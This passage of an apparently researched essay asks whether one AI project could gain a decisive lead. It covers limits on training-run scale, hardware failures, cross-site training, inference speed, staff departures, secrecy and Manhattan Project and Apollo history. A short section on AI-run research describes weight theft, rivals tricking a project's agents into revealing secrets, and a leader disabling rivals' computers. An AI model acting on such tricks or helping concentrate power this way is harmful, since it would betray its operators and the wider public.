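Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the threshold in about three years if they kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models released in 2026, which is 200 times lower than the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that this ceiling includes the later stages of training. As a reply to that post points out, the largest Claude models could have used more, since the ceiling applies only to "most" of the models.

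Research on batch sizes has been mildly encouraging for very large training runs. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a finding that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, so a run on 100 times as much text could use batches 8.7 times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption implies batches 4.6 times as large, and their optimistic one implies about 21 times. The 0.47 exponent comes from a model with only 302 million weights, so it may not hold for the largest models.

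The critical batch size also grows during a training run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their billion-parameter model was slightly better than the original version after 43% fewer steps.

Networks have improved too. Nvidia's newer systems connect 72 chips at a speed once available only to the eight chips in one server. But ordinary engineering problems can stop a training run from scaling long before it reaches any theoretical limit. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that training jobs often speed up well as the first few machines are added and then level off, partly because of how traffic spreads across the network.

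### Failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail. In a conventional training run, one broken chip can stop all the others, because they need its results to start the next step.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. That is one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years of operation for a single chip. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and a run on a million chips every three minutes.

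After a failure, the chips go back to the last saved version of the model and repeat the work done since. If each failure set a run back ten minutes, Meta's run would lose about 5% of its time, the run on 100,000 chips would lose a third, and the run on a million chips would make no progress. This is a diseconomy of scale in the strict sense, and it comes from hardware failures rather than management or motives. Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time, largely by automating the recovery.

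*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a way to make chips less dependent on each other, so that fewer have to stop when one fails. The method divides the chips into several groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model. The groups keep training while they send their weights, a piece at a time, to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. If one group fails, the others continue without it.

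The Google team simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year, almost six times as often as in Meta's run. The table shows the share of available computing time that went into useful work.

| Chips | One group, stops for every failure | One group, continues without failed chips | Eight groups | Sixteen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
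| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Dividing the chips into M groups allows about M times as many chips at the same efficiency. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster would need about 14 million chips to fail as often as the cluster in the bottom row. Engineers therefore seem able to push back the limit set by failures a long way, although failures never disappear.

Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained the standard way. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, a model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for standard training without failures. But the experiments actually ran on thousands of chips, and the largest model had 9 billion weights. A real cluster of a million chips would probably also fail in ways the simulation did not cover.

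### Power and cooling at one site

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site needs both a very large power supply and a way of getting rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computers at each site can draw:

| Site | Capacity in November 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW by 2028 |
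| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW by 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW by 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other equipment can add 20% to 40% to the power a site needs at its peak. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

Heat can also slow a training run directly. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that giving some chips larger pieces of work, which should make them more efficient, can heat them so much that they automatically slow down. When all the chips have to finish a step together, a few hot ones can delay the rest.

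The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, so the trend implies roughly 1.3 million by November 2026. At 40% of their nominal speed, those chips could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in three months, a fifth of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would take them just over two days. Most of 2026's Claude models therefore needed far less computing than the largest site could supply, though sites are usually used for other work too.

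### Training across several sites

A project that can't get enough power at one site can use several sites. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, over 500 times the 9-microsecond delay in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model. If two sites that far apart shared the work within every layer, the 400 exchanges in each step would take two seconds.

If each site holds a full copy of the model, the sites need to exchange results only once per step, so the 5-millisecond delay hardly matters. Bandwidth matters more. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, a site has to send 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit per second.

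Faster connections are already on sale. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial system that runs two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, one of the system's suppliers, gives the bandwidth as 136 terabits a second, enough to send those 16 trillion bits in about an eighth of a second. A message takes 0.9 milliseconds to go there and back, and about 0.8 of that is the time light needs to travel the distance in optical fibre.

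NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed it reached at a single site. The test shows that distance need not be a serious obstacle, though NVIDIA has an interest in the result because it sells the equipment. The test used only about 3,000 chips, so it does not show how well the method works with a million.

Sites without fast connections between them can exchange results less often. DiLoCo, the Google DeepMind method behind the failure-resistant version, lets each site train its copy for many steps before combining it with the others. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo matched standard training at predicting text with up to eight copies, and tolerated delays of several seconds. It adds that few studies had tested models trained this way on practical tasks after further training.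 The Google team has since reported that its version doesn't harm later training and needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

It also makes better use of chips that are free for only part of the day. When the team doubled the number of chips for half of the computing in a run, total time fell by 25%. Standard training gained nothing, because adding distant chips took too long.

The model performs worse if the sites wait too little for each other. In one experiment, some groups had faster chips than others. Waiting for all eight groups before each merge left chips idle 16% of the time. When the central program merged as soon as one group was ready, no chips were idle, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short wait, which the program fitted into spare time, raised the score to 37.0% without leaving any chips idle.

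*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo improved relative to standard training as models grew, and sometimes outperformed it. If this trend continues, distance between sites will matter least for the largest training runs, which most need several sites. But the sites still have to share one batch, so the critical batch size still limits how many chips can usefully work at once.

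A dominant project's rivals could use the same methods. *Agora* (2026) describes a training run in which people contributed chips over the ordinary internet. Above a minimum connection speed, bandwidth did not limit the run, but latency and chip type did. Smaller owners might eventually pool their chips to train a model that none of them could train alone.

### The speed of one reply and the number of users

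Running a finished model is called *inference*. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the model has to pass the text through all its layers in order. If it has 100 layers with two multiplications per layer, and each multiplication takes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of 9 microseconds, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds.

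The chips also have to read the weights from memory for every token. More chips can share the reading, but they can't shorten the 1.8 milliseconds. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, H100s would give roughly these speeds if the two delays simply added up:

| Chips | Reading the weights | Passing through the layers | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 ms | 1.8 ms | 210 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 ms | 1.8 ms | 480 |
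| 10,000 | 0.03 ms | 1.8 ms | 550 |

Increasing the number of chips from 1,000 to 10,000 makes a reply only about 15% faster. A problem that required ten million sequential reasoning tokens would take at least five hours.

Engineers can also raise a model's maximum speed by building chips with shorter delays or training models with fewer layers. Another technique uses a small model to predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If three predictions are right on average, each pass yields four tokens. These techniques might make a model many times faster, but none of them lets a project increase speed without limit by adding chips.

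Serving many users is much easier to divide, because their separate agents don't need to communicate. A broken chip interrupts only the users it was serving. Sharing a chip also makes each user cheaper to serve. An H100 can use each byte it reads from memory about 300 times before calculation becomes the bottleneck, so it could in principle write the next token for 300 users in about the time it needs for one. In practice the number is lower, because each user's conversation also takes up memory. This economy of scale stops at a few hundred users per copy, so it gives a giant project little advantage over a medium-sized one.

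A project can therefore run millions of AI researchers much more easily than it can run one researcher who thinks a million times faster. On work that has to happen in sequence, its best agents might be barely faster than those of a rival with a hundredth of its chips.

### One system and one owner

These limits apply to a single system, such as one training run or one reply, but an owner can have many systems. If a site can't draw more than two gigawatts, a company can build 20 sites. If a training run can't use more than a million chips efficiently, a company with 20 million can train 20 models at once. Money and the supply of computing power are more likely to limit the owner. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. It expected that they might take a much larger share within a few years, after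 which their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

A limit on the size of a single training run would matter if the best model needed a run close to that limit. Suppose nobody can train efficiently beyond 2 × 10^28 operations, and one project has enough chips for 10^30 while its rival has enough for 2 × 10^28. Both would train models of about the same size, despite the leader's fifty-fold advantage in chips. The leader could still use its remaining chips to run experiments, which might give it better algorithms, or to train several different models that don't share the same mistakes.

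Below the limit, the need for a very large training run favors the largest project. If the best model takes 10^28 operations to train and only one project can assemble enough chips, rivals can't match it by dividing the work into smaller runs. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that such a large run isn't yet necessary.

Training now also includes more work that divides easily. In reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for success at tasks, many copies of the model can attempt different problems with little communication, and the project then uses their results to update the model. The updates still have to happen in order. The more a model's ability depends on this stage, the less a limit on the earlier text-prediction stage would restrain the project.

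Even if the limit did bind, and a rival trained a model as good as the leader's, the leader could run 50 times as many copies of its own.

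## Staff departures and new laboratories

When a researcher resigns, an AI project keeps its chips but may lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. Code and documents record part of that knowledge, but the rest is *tacit knowledge*, or skill that people acquire through experience, such as a sense of which promising results in a small experiment will disappear in a large one. Tacit knowledge usually moves between companies when the people who have it change jobs.

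Suppose the leading project has 100 researchers and its only rival has 50. If ten of the leader's researchers leave to design drugs, its staffing advantage falls from 2:1 to 1.8:1. If they join the rival instead, the advantage falls to 1.5:1, and the rival also learns methods that the leader spent years developing. If they start their own laboratory, the leader has two competitors.

Secrets are also harder to keep in a larger organisation. If each person who understands a method has a 1% chance each year of taking it to a rival, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10% with ten such people, 63% with 100, and almost certain with 1,000. A project can share each secret with fewer people, but then its researchers learn less from each other.

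Research on other industries suggests that employers are hurt more when staff leave for new firms than when they leave for established ones. *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* found this in census data on American legal services. It also found that employees with high earnings were less likely to leave than others, but those who did leave were more likely to go to a new firm than to an established one. *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance* (Dahl and Gjerløv-Juel, 2022) found that a start-up in the same industry did extra harm to the old employer only when the leavers transferred skills or other assets to it.

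Complex knowledge may also be easier to take to a new firm than to an established one. Ganco (2013) found that complexity makes it harder for rivals to acquire knowledge by hiring, though such knowledge may still reach start-ups. This may be because a single recruit brings only one part of a complicated process, while a founding team can bring most of it. Training a large language model is complicated, so several people resigning together may threaten a leading laboratory more than the same number leaving separately.

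### Fairchild and its spin-offs

In 1957 eight employees left the California laboratory of William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, because they disliked how he ran it. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which became a pioneer of the integrated circuit. Fairchild's own staff then began to leave, including two of the original eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who founded Intel in 1968. The Computer History Museum describes an industry family tree from 1986 that traces 126 semiconductor companies directly to Fairchild.

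Steven Klepper's *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009) used a stricter count, linking each company to its main founder's previous employer. By this count, Fairchild produced 24 of the 91 spin-offs he identified, more than any other company. By 1980 four of them (Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and Signetics) had 32% of the market. Fairchild had 7%, and its share had never exceeded 13%.

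The founders seem to have brought their technology with them. Nearly all the Silicon Valley companies that entered the integrated-circuit business descended from Fairchild in some way, and 92% of them made the most advanced type of circuit from the start, compared with 47% of entrants elsewhere. Only 13% of all the companies that began with other types ever made the advanced one, so companies that started without the knowledge rarely acquired it later.

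Klepper also found that companies with a larger market share produced more spin-offs. A leader that keeps creating its own competitors would struggle to become dominant. But larger firms seem to have had fewer spin-offs per employee. Texas Instruments had very few, although it was consistently bigger than Fairchild and just as inventive. Texas Instruments never dominated the industry either, so something other than departing staff must have limited it.

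The early car industry around Detroit developed in a similar way, as Klepper (2007) had already argued. Staff from Olds Motor Works and other leading companies founded many of the firms that overtook those companies. The nine spin-offs with both a leading parent and very large starting capital had an 87% lower risk of closing in any year than comparable firms. But the number of American car makers fell from 272 in 1909 to nine in 1941, while output grew enormously. Spin-offs can therefore replace an industry's leaders without preventing a few firms from dominating it.

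### Agreements not to compete

Employers can try to keep knowledge in-house with *non-compete agreements*, in which employees promise not to join or found a competitor for some time after they leave. Massachusetts enforces these agreements and California doesn't. Gilson (1999) argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* that this difference helps explain why Silicon Valley prospered while Route 128, the technology district outside Boston, declined. Engineers in California could change employers freely and take their knowledge with them.

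The rule dates from the 1870s, when the new state of California was trying to make a coherent legal system out of Spanish, Mexican and English law. No politician there planned its effects, but Gilson thought it solved a problem that companies could not have solved themselves. Each would gain from hiring its neighbours' engineers but would also like to stop its own from leaving.

The two regions differed in other ways too. The regional scholar AnnaLee Saxenian had credited Silicon Valley's more open business culture, and Gilson replied that the law had helped to create that culture. A comparison of two regions can't settle this, but Michigan offers a better test because in 1985 it repealed, apparently by mistake, a ban on non-competes dating from 1905. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there changed employers less often afterwards, especially those with narrow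 specialities. The ban had been in force for most of the years in which Detroit's car makers multiplied.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where the law lets their researchers leave and immediately join a competitor, as long as they don't take confidential files. That law could change. Gilson warned about a doctrine called "inevitable disclosure", under which a judge can block a move because the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets. A government that ran its own AI project could go further and make the project's methods state secrets.

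Faster progress would make even a short ban on joining a competitor more effective. If the best training methods change completely every year, a researcher who has to wait a year will arrive with outdated methods.

### Departures from AI laboratories

Former employees of OpenAI and Google have founded many of the newer AI laboratories. The table lists some of the best known.

| Laboratory | Start | Founders | Early funding |
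|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and others from OpenAI | $124 million in 2021 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | $1 billion in 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati and others from OpenAI | $2 billion in 2025 |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Harsh Mehta | $1.2 billion by November 2026 |
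| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean and three colleagues from Google | $1.2 billion by December 2026 |

Mirendil's total combines two rounds of investment reported in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Discovery Loop's other founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The company has 43 employees (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*), so investors have put in about $28 million per employee. Much of that will presumably pay for chips, but the investors are clearly backing the company because of its people.

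People often leave because they disagree with their employer about what to do. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, based a theory of spin-offs on such disputes. Noam Shazeer's departure from Google, where he helped invent the Transformer, fits the theory well. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体, in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), reports that he left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot he had built. He then co-founded Character.AI, and Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back. A large company can easily end up rejecting good ideas because it has more of them than it can pursue and more to lose from a failure.

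Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes with AI, left Google for Anthropic the same week, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Established laboratories also recruit from the new ones. *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. One went to Meta, two returned to OpenAI, and the fourth, Lilian Weng, reportedly also joined OpenAI, to lead research on AI that improves itself.

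Competition for staff has become very expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The investment firm SignalFire estimated that year that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's advantage may not last, because people who join for the money are easier for a rival to hire away. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned his staff that more and more people are joining for the money and not for the mission.

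Some departures take skilled people from a leading AI laboratory without creating or strengthening a rival. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, raised $215 million for an automated drug-chemistry laboratory. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was also leaving to start a drug-discovery company.

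### Whether departures erode a lead

Anthropic is the best evidence that departing staff can build a laboratory that rivals the one they left. Its founders, several of whom had helped build GPT-3, left OpenAI when GPT-3 was the world's best-known language model. In November 2026 Epoch AI found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. If the founders had stayed, OpenAI would have kept their skills and had one fewer serious competitor. It might still have lost its lead, since Google reached the frontier without splitting off from another laboratory.

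Anthropic also needed far more money than its founders could raise at the start. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in it and supplied it with chips. Both had reasons to support a competitor to OpenAI, which had a close partnership with Microsoft. A leader's rivals can therefore help a spin-off catch up.

Without that kind of support, talented founders have often fallen behind. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 and raised more than $1.3 billion. Two years later Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. Google rehired Character.AI's founders, including Shazeer. Both moves returned the founders' knowledge to a large company.

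The cost of a single training run probably does not stop new laboratories. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip and 40% of the chip's nominal speed, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A run of that size is Kaplan's ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026, and Discovery Loop could afford eight such runs. But Anthropic needs so little computing partly because it has found better methods. A newcomer would have to know those methods or spend heavily on experiments to rediscover them, so people who already know them are very valuable.

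Some new laboratories hope to need less computing. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and fewer chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If it succeeds, a small group that leaves a large project will have a much better chance of catching up.

Hiring individual star researchers has had less visible effects. Despite Meta's offers in 2025, the strongest models in late 2026 still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When Shazeer and Jumper left Google, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported doubts about whether the company could stay at the forefront. Google's models had already lost their top places on the leaderboards, so staff may have been leaving because it was behind. By October, Google was closer to the top of Epoch AI's index than it had been since February. Work on the models behind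 that gain may have started before the June departures, which could still hurt Google later.

A new laboratory may not be fully independent of the company its founders left. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop, and Google invested in Mirendil. These stakes give Google a share of any success and perhaps some influence. If a leading project owned large parts of every company its staff founded, departures would still create new laboratories but would do less to spread power.

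### Other ways that knowledge spreads

Companies often give knowledge away or sell it. Klepper notes that AT&T, whose scientists invented the transistor, licensed its patents and shared its know-how widely under pressure from competition authorities. Google published the Transformer in 2017, so OpenAI could use the design without hiring any of its inventors. Laboratories also release models for anyone to download, and competitors can train their own models on the answers from a model they pay to use.

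Theft can involve staff too. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies. The files held far more detail than he could have remembered, and he had access to them only because he worked at Google.

It is hard to tell how much knowledge spreads through people, because a rival that adopts a leader's method six months after hiring one of its researchers may have learned it from her, read about it, or invented it independently. Economists can sometimes trace ideas through patents. *Turnover Alchemy*, in strategy+business, describes a study of 154 semiconductor firms over 15 years. After an employee moved from one firm to another, each firm cited the other's patents more often. Former colleagues may keep talking, so a leader that loses staff can also learn from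 the firms that hire them.

AI laboratories keep many of their best methods secret, which makes it hard to trace whether departing staff take those methods to new employers. One test would be to compare what each recruit had worked on with where the new laboratory later improved. If a laboratory hires a specialist in training data and then improves much more in that area than in others, the recruit is a likely cause. Outsiders rarely know enough about the laboratories' work to make that comparison.

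### Fewer people who know the secrets

If AI agents take over the research, much less knowledge may leave with people. Bostrom argued that rivals could not poach or bribe an AI's loyal parts as they can human employees. Later writers add that the number of humans who understand the important methods could fall towards zero, and that a human spy cannot join a workforce of AIs. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who know a secret from 1,000 to ten reduces the yearly chance of a leak from near certainty to 10%.

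Leaks through departing staff might also become too slow to matter. Suppose a rival needs six months to hire a researcher and put her knowledge to use. If AI has made the leader's progress ten times faster, the leader will make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in five years.

That argument applies only if the rival works at human speed. A rival with good AI of its own could copy faster too, and copying is usually easier than inventing because the finished product provides clues. The outcome depends on how far behind the rival's AI is. A project could also reveal less by selling access to its models without releasing them, as Google sells advertising on its search engine without publishing the code. Customers could still learn from the models' answers, though.

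A stolen model would be worth more to a rival than any recruit. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and each copy could start work at once with everything the model had learned in training. Automation makes the theft more valuable because the model then has many of the skills that used to leave with staff. The weights don't include instructions for training a better model, but a model that can do AI research could help work out how to train one.

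The leader would still have some protection. A thief with few chips could run few copies, and the stolen model would soon be out of date if the leader kept improving its own. The leader could also limit how fast data leaves its buildings. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take 23 days to send, which would give guards time to notice. A rival might instead trick the project's agents into revealing secrets, and a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the others.

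Each of the few remaining humans would matter more than any single employee does now. Each might be able to see the whole research programme and order the agents to collect its results in one place. Rivals could concentrate their money and spies on those people. If that raised each person's yearly chance of leaking from 1% to 10%, ten insiders would have a 65% chance of at least one leak in a year, slightly more than 100 insiders would have at 1%. In the 1940s, a few spies inside the American atomic bomb project passed valuable secrets to the Soviet Union.

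## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Soviet computing

Governments have sometimes tried to gain a large lead in one technology by putting all the work under a single programme. The usual examples of success are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. The Soviet Union's Moon programme and its plan for a national computer network both failed. The programmes also differed in how far they concentrated people and money, how they coordinated the work and how long any lead lasted.

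### The Manhattan Project

In 1942 the US Army took charge of research on an atomic bomb, because scientists feared that Germany was building one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the work cost about $2.2 billion by 1946 and took 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. Their number peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013).

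A bomb needed either uranium rich in a rare form called uranium-235, or plutonium, which nuclear reactors produce. Nobody knew which production method would yield enough material in time, so the project's head, General Leslie Groves, paid for several at once. The table shows spending to the end of 1945, taken from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013).

| Part of the project | Purpose | Cost |
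|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium with electromagnets | $478 million |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by thermal diffusion | $16 million |
| Hanford | Making plutonium in reactors | $390 million |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up material for the reactors | $27 million |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | $74 million |

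About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing bomb material and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory most people associate with the project. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to the bomb but could not have built it alone. German physicists understood much of the theory, but Germany never came close to building the factories needed to produce the material.

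Groves built three enrichment plants and a set of reactors for the same purpose because he wanted speed and insurance against failure. A company trying to keep its costs down probably would not have done so. Groves controlled all the plants, so he could change what each one was for. In 1944 Oppenheimer realised that thermal diffusion, which was too weak to make bomb material by itself, could give the other plants a better starting material. Groves had a contractor build S-50, a thermal diffusion plant, within months, and by 1945 uranium was passing through the three plants in turn.

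The Manhattan Project cost far more than planned. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, estimated $400 million in December 1942, about a fifth of the final cost. Congress could not object, because hardly any of its members knew what the money was for. By February 1944 its leaders had given the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check".

### What secrecy cost

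Groves told his staff only what they needed for their own jobs, a policy called compartmentalisation. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was the only person who knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. This gave him great control but made it harder for the sites to learn from each other. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos, he found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, a danger the Army had not told them about.

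Many scientists resented the policy. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, opposed it openly and spent the rest of the war outside the project's mainstream, according to *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the Department of Energy's OSTI. Oppenheimer insisted on an exception for Los Alamos, where senior scientists discussed their problems at weekly meetings. This openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb would blow itself apart too early. Within weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives.

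The free discussion also helped Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos who gave the new design to the Soviet Union. Stalin knew about the bomb project even though it was kept secret from most of Congress. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks. Yet *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that the project's security staff, who listened to telephone calls and read private letters, did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

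### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. American officials had expected a much longer lead. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered 1953 the most likely date. Wellerstein attributes such errors partly to the belief that the bomb depended on one "secret" that the United States could keep.

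Besides spies, Stalin's government had excellent physicists, prisoners forced to mine uranium, and proof from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. The Americans had also published an official account of their production methods in August 1945. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Britain followed with its own bomb in 1952, under William Penney, who brought home his experience from Los Alamos, much as the founders of new AI laboratories have brought experience from their previous employers.

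The United States had very few bombs for most of its four-year nuclear monopoly, which limited its ability to impose terms on the rest of the world. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The crash programme had met its deadline, but the government had not decided what should follow. Many of the scientists had gone back to their universities, and the wartime plants had declined.

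Even 50 bombs gave the United States only limited power over the Soviet Union. In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, despite the American monopoly on atomic bombs. President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. In 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

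The American government also chose not to use its advantage fully. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war before Stalin had a bomb. Truman instead proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected. A more ruthless leader with more bombs might have gained more, so the episode does not prove that a four-year lead is harmless.

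A similar lead in AI could be worth more. AI models already do some of the research on their successors, whereas atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs or run a factory. A project can also run a newly trained model on all its chips at once, while bombs were built a few at a time. If AI efficiency doubled every year, a rival four years behind would be 16 times less efficient. A leader that could also disable its rivals' weapons or computers would not need to invade them.

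### Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service. At its peak in 1966, it took 0.4% of American output, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. NASA as a whole took about twice that. NASA's administrator, James Webb, had roughly doubled his engineers' estimate before giving it to Congress, so Apollo stayed close to its budget.

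NASA directed the programme but built little of the equipment. In *Apollo: A Retrospective Analysis* (1994), the historian Roger Launius reports that contractors employed 376,700 people on NASA's projects in 1965. NASA employed about 34,000, or roughly one for every eleven contractor employees. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the craft that landed on the Moon.

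With the work divided among so many companies, a change by one could cause problems for another. If Grumman's lander gained weight, for example, the rocket might not be able to lift it. George Mueller, who took over NASA's human spaceflight programmes in 1963, brought in managers from the Air Force, which had faced similar problems with its missiles. One of them, General Samuel Phillips, introduced *configuration management*, which required engineers to record the exact design of every part and get a board's approval before changing it. The board checked how each change would affect cost, schedule and neighbouring parts.

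A contractor therefore had to meet a written specification for how its part connected to others, but didn't need to keep up with hundreds of other contractors. Similarly, the agents in a surgical team contact each other only when their parts depend on one another. In *The Secret of Apollo* (2002), Stephen Johnson gives these methods much of the credit for the programme's success. They produced a lot of paperwork, but helped engineers find parts that didn't fit together before they reached the launch pad.

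Mueller also saved time by testing whole rockets. Engineers normally flew a new first stage with dummy upper stages and added the real ones in later tests. Mueller ordered them to fly all three working stages together on the Saturn V's first launch, in November 1967. The launch succeeded, but if it had failed, NASA would have found it harder to tell which stage had caused the failure.

The system did not prevent control loss. In late 1965 Phillips sent North American Aviation a severe criticism of its management and workmanship. In January 1967 a fire in one of the company's spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test. Webb, the head of NASA, did not know about Phillips's findings when a senator asked him about them a few weeks later.

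Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. No other country has landed people on the Moon, so in a narrow sense the lead has lasted more than half a century. But the lead brought the United States prestige and very little power over its rivals, and few governments thought catching up was worth the cost. The United States itself has not landed anyone there since December 1972. From 2011 to 2020 its astronauts could reach orbit only by buying seats on Russian rockets.

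### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet Union beat the United States to the first satellite and the first human spaceflight. Its Moon programme, as the historian Asif Siddiqi describes it in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), was less centralised than the American one, even though the state owned all the factories. Several design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer, competed for the support of ministers, generals and party leaders.

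The Soviet government did not formally commit to a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Even then, it split the work between two bureaus. Sergei Korolev's was to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and Vladimir Chelomei's was to fly one around it with a different rocket and spacecraft. Both projects needed scarce engineers and test equipment, and military missiles had priority for much of the money.

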